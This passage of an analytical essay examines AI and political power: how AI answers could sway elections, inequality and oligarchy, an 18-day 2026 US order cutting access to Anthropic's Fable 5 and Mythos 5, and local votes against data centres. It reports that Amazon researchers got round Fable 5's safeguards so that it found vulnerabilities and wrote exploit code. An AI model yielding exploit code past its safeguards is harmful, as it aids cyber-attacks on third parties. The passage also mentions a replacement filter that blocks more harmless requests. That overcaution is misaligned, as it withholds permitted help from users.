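The other link is control over information. People increasingly get summaries and answers from AI instead of reading the sources, so developers influence what people learn. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, a fifth of them ask the same AI model about an election, and a slight bias changes the votes of 2 percent of those who ask. If those 40,000 votes all go from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by 80,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points. This is enough to decide a close election, but the 2 percent is only an assumption. If people use several competing models, the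 biases may partly cancel out.

Krugman's *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* links inequality to a fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Suppose the richest tenth of households receive 25 percent of wages and 80 percent of capital income. If the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent, these households' share of national income rises from 47 to 52.5 percent.

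For this to lead to oligarchy, or rule by a wealthy few, the rich must turn their extra money into political control. The midterms suggest that this is difficult when voters already care about an issue. It may be easier with technical rules that few voters follow. Cowgill and colleagues' merger results fit this, since companies spend most of their political money on lobbying, which gets less public attention than elections.

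### Eighteen days in June

Governments can use domestic companies to pressure people in other countries. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this weaponised interdependence. Many international networks depend on a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut others off. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions.

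AI services have similar hubs, and most of them are American. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defence partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

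The government was worried that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyber-attacks. Researchers at Amazon, which sells models of its own, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write exploit code.

The legal basis for the order was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

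On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the rest of the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had by then made security commitments. The company had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, a share of its computing capacity and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

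This is strong evidence of a government's power over a company. Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order that let the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that participation was voluntary. But a developer that has lost its newest products for 18 days has a strong reason to take part. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first.

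The order also left competitors free to sell. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic, and mentions speculation that it did so because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. The government has not published its reasons. If the government can stop one company's sales with a private letter, companies may hesitate to criticise it, whatever its reasons were in this case.

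The government's power over foreign users was weaker, because they could turn to other models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and one of its own older models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but a government test centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order did little for security and gave OpenAI an advantage. But the government lifted the order only after Anthropic had made its promises, so access to rival models may not have been the reason.

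Suppose Fable 5 is worth $10 per task to a German company, GPT-5.5 is worth $9, a Chinese open-weight model is worth $7, and all three have the same price. Losing Fable 5 would cost the company $1 per task. If Washington ordered every American developer to stop serving Germany, the company would lose $3 per task. The American government can therefore do more damage than any single developer, because it can order them all to stop. A German model worth $8 would reduce the loss to $2, which is one reason countries consider producing their own AI.

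These numbers would be different for Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A foreign bank that relied on it for defence would not have found an equal substitute. Rival models therefore limit a government's power least where one developer is far ahead, which matters most in fields such as cyber-security.

The order also hurt American interests by taking the models away from American users and giving foreign customers a reason to keep a second supplier. If Washington uses this power often, foreign companies may build their systems around Chinese or open-weight models, and later orders would then affect fewer people.

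### What local voters can refuse

AI companies can sell to almost any country from a distance, but they have to put their data centres somewhere. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the measures were in 10 states and would restrict construction in various ways. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons.

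These votes may not represent the whole country, since communities are most likely to hold one when residents already object. But a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites found that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. The objections make economic sense, because the area bears the noise and the demand for electricity and water while most of the income goes elsewhere.

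How much power this gives voters depends on how many places refuse. Suppose developers need 10 sites and 50 towns have suitable land and electricity. If 10 towns refuse, developers still have 40 to choose from and can make them compete. If 40 refuse, developers need every remaining town, and each can demand large concessions, such as lower electricity bills for residents or a share of the revenue. Developers could also build abroad, but they would then have to deal with another government.

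Refusing new data centres can also protect the companies that voters are angry with. If data centres become harder to build, the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity can charge higher rents, and newcomers will struggle to enter the market. The effect is like that of the rule in Cowgill and colleagues' model that keeps out a competing product, except that the established firms don't have to lobby for it.

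Local voters also have little control over AI itself. A town can reject a data centre, but its residents can still use models that run in another state, and the vote gives them no say over what those models cost or who may use them. Towns could do more to spread power by using these votes to bargain. For example, a town could allow a data centre on condition that the owner rents part of it to smaller developers, which would help the newcomers that a ban keeps out.
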